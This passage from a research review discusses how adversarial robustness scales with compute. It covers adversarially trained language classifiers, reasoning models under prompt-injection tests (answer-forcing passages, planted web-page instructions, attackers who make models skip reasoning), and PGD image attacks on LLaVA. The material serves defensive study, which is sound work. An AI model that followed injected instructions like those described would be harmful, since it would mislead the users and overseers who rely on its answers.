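The test was easy to pass. Individual runs typically differed from the fitted curve by a factor of about 1.8, so a 95% interval has to cover at least a tenfold range of costs. The next largest Pythia model is about half the size, and an exponent of 0.60 implies that doubling the size raises the cost by a factor of only 1.5, so the result can't distinguish the formula from a guess that the cost would stay the same. There is better evidence for the formula: Canale could reject a constant cost over the whole range of sizes, and leaving out each size in turn gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66.

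More seriously, the training recipe changed with model size. To use similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and they strengthened the training attacks over the course of each run. The small models therefore trained against weak attacks for many rounds, which probably inflated their training compute and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the overall exponent is too low.

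Extrapolating to much larger models is risky even if the fit is right for the models measured. Canale proves that if the true compute needed for defence is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the compute needed for large ones. For example, if the compute is $n^{0.5} + 0.001\,n^{1.2}$, where $n$ is size relative to the smallest model, the second term makes up only 6% of the total at the largest size in the study ($n \approx 340$). At $n = 10^6$ it makes up 94%, and defence compute grows faster than pretraining compute. The spam results bend slightly in this direction, though this could be chance ($p = 0.06$).

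The exponent also varied between tasks:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or not | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Do two passwords match? | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Which word is longer? | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The registered rule uses wider intervals to allow for testing several analyses at once. Under this rule, the first three count as cases where defence grows more slowly than model size, and the last is undecided.

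All four results come from models trained against the gradient-guided attack. When Howe and colleagues trained with random endings instead, no model of any size reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, so they could not fit a curve for the compute needed to reach the target. Image networks trained against a single-step attack had similarly failed against PGD. Each exponent applies only to a particular training method, and a poor method may not reach the target with any amount of compute.

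### More compute per answer

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it responds. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without adversarially training them for the tasks.

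In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of these cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even when the attacker also used more resources.

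Attackers' success sometimes rose at first, because a model has to be able to solve the problem before it can give the answer the attacker wants, which is the right answer plus one. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, attackers could also sometimes get the model to skip its reasoning or waste it.

The main exception was requests for harmful information. Some requests in the test are acceptable in certain contexts, and an automated attacker could find a context where answering did not clearly break the rules. More reasoning did not help in those cases. Zaremba and colleagues say a model needs clear rules, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to tell instructions from other text, and that extra reasoning only helps it apply the rules to unfamiliar cases.

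Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but that robustness consistently fell as reasoning increased if the attacker could see the intermediate steps.

Images were another weakness. Zaremba and colleagues used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to attack a different set of models. The photographs fooled a version of o1 with image input 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning.

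McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tried to explain this failure. They hypothesize that extra compute at inference time helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so a model needs some robustness before reasoning can add to it.

They tested three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with no, light and heavy adversarial training. They asked about an object's shape, colour or texture, told the model to trust an accompanying text over the picture, and repeated a true description up to five times. PGD then altered the image to force a particular wrong answer. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attack needed:

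| Adversarial training | Budget | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255 the attack never succeeded within 100 steps against the heavily trained model. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the experiment used only four images, and repeating the correct answer in the prompt is a very crude substitute for reasoning.

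McDonald and colleagues also returned to the 200 photographs and asked the models to classify them with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Adversarial training | Attacked images, without and with reasoning | Unmodified images, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0%, 44.5% | 69.5%, 82.0% |
| Light | 56.0%, 65.5% | 61.5%, 71.0% |
| Heavy | 62.0%, 73.0% | 62.0%, 72.5% |

On attacked images, only the gains of the two adversarially trained models were significant at the 0.01 level. The gain of the model without adversarial training had a p-value of 0.042, which would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. It was three points smaller than the lightly trained model's gain, a difference of six photographs. Reasoning helped the heavily trained model about equally with and without the attack, so it mostly improved the model's image recognition in general.

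Size did not substitute for adversarial training. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter model on the attacked photographs from 27.0% to 27.5%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter model from 13.0% to 18.0%. These two models chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not comparable with LLaVA's. In another test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained much from longer reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

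### Bearing on the image forecasts

The language results look far better than the image ones. A CIFAR-10 network with the record network's clean accuracy would need 84.3% robust accuracy to meet Canale's 10% target. That is slightly above the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives for existing generated images. The spam classifiers met the target using a fraction of a percent of their pretraining compute.

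Much of this contrast probably comes from differences between the tests. An email with ten odd tokens at the end still contains the whole original message, and a classifier could in principle learn to ignore the ending. An attack on a small photograph alters the image and can leave the labelled object unrecognisable. Howe and colleagues checked that their attacks did not change the correct answer, so accuracy on their tasks has no comparable limit. The attack on the spam classifiers also ran for only 128 search steps, and its success rate kept rising with more.

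Canale's exponent can't replace the ones in the image formulas because it describes how the compute needed to reach one fixed target changes as models grow, while the image formulas describe how accuracy rises with compute. The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs also depends mainly on a ceiling that the language experiments did not measure. These experiments give no reason to expect faster progress on CIFAR-10.

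Reasoning is more relevant, because the image formulas count only training compute. If longer reasoning could replace adversarial training, the estimate would no longer apply. The results on attacked photographs suggest that it can't, since reasoning helped little without adversarial training. Even a large gain might not appear in the RobustBench record that people have been forecasting, because the benchmark's entry rules exclude reasoning models that sample their answers.
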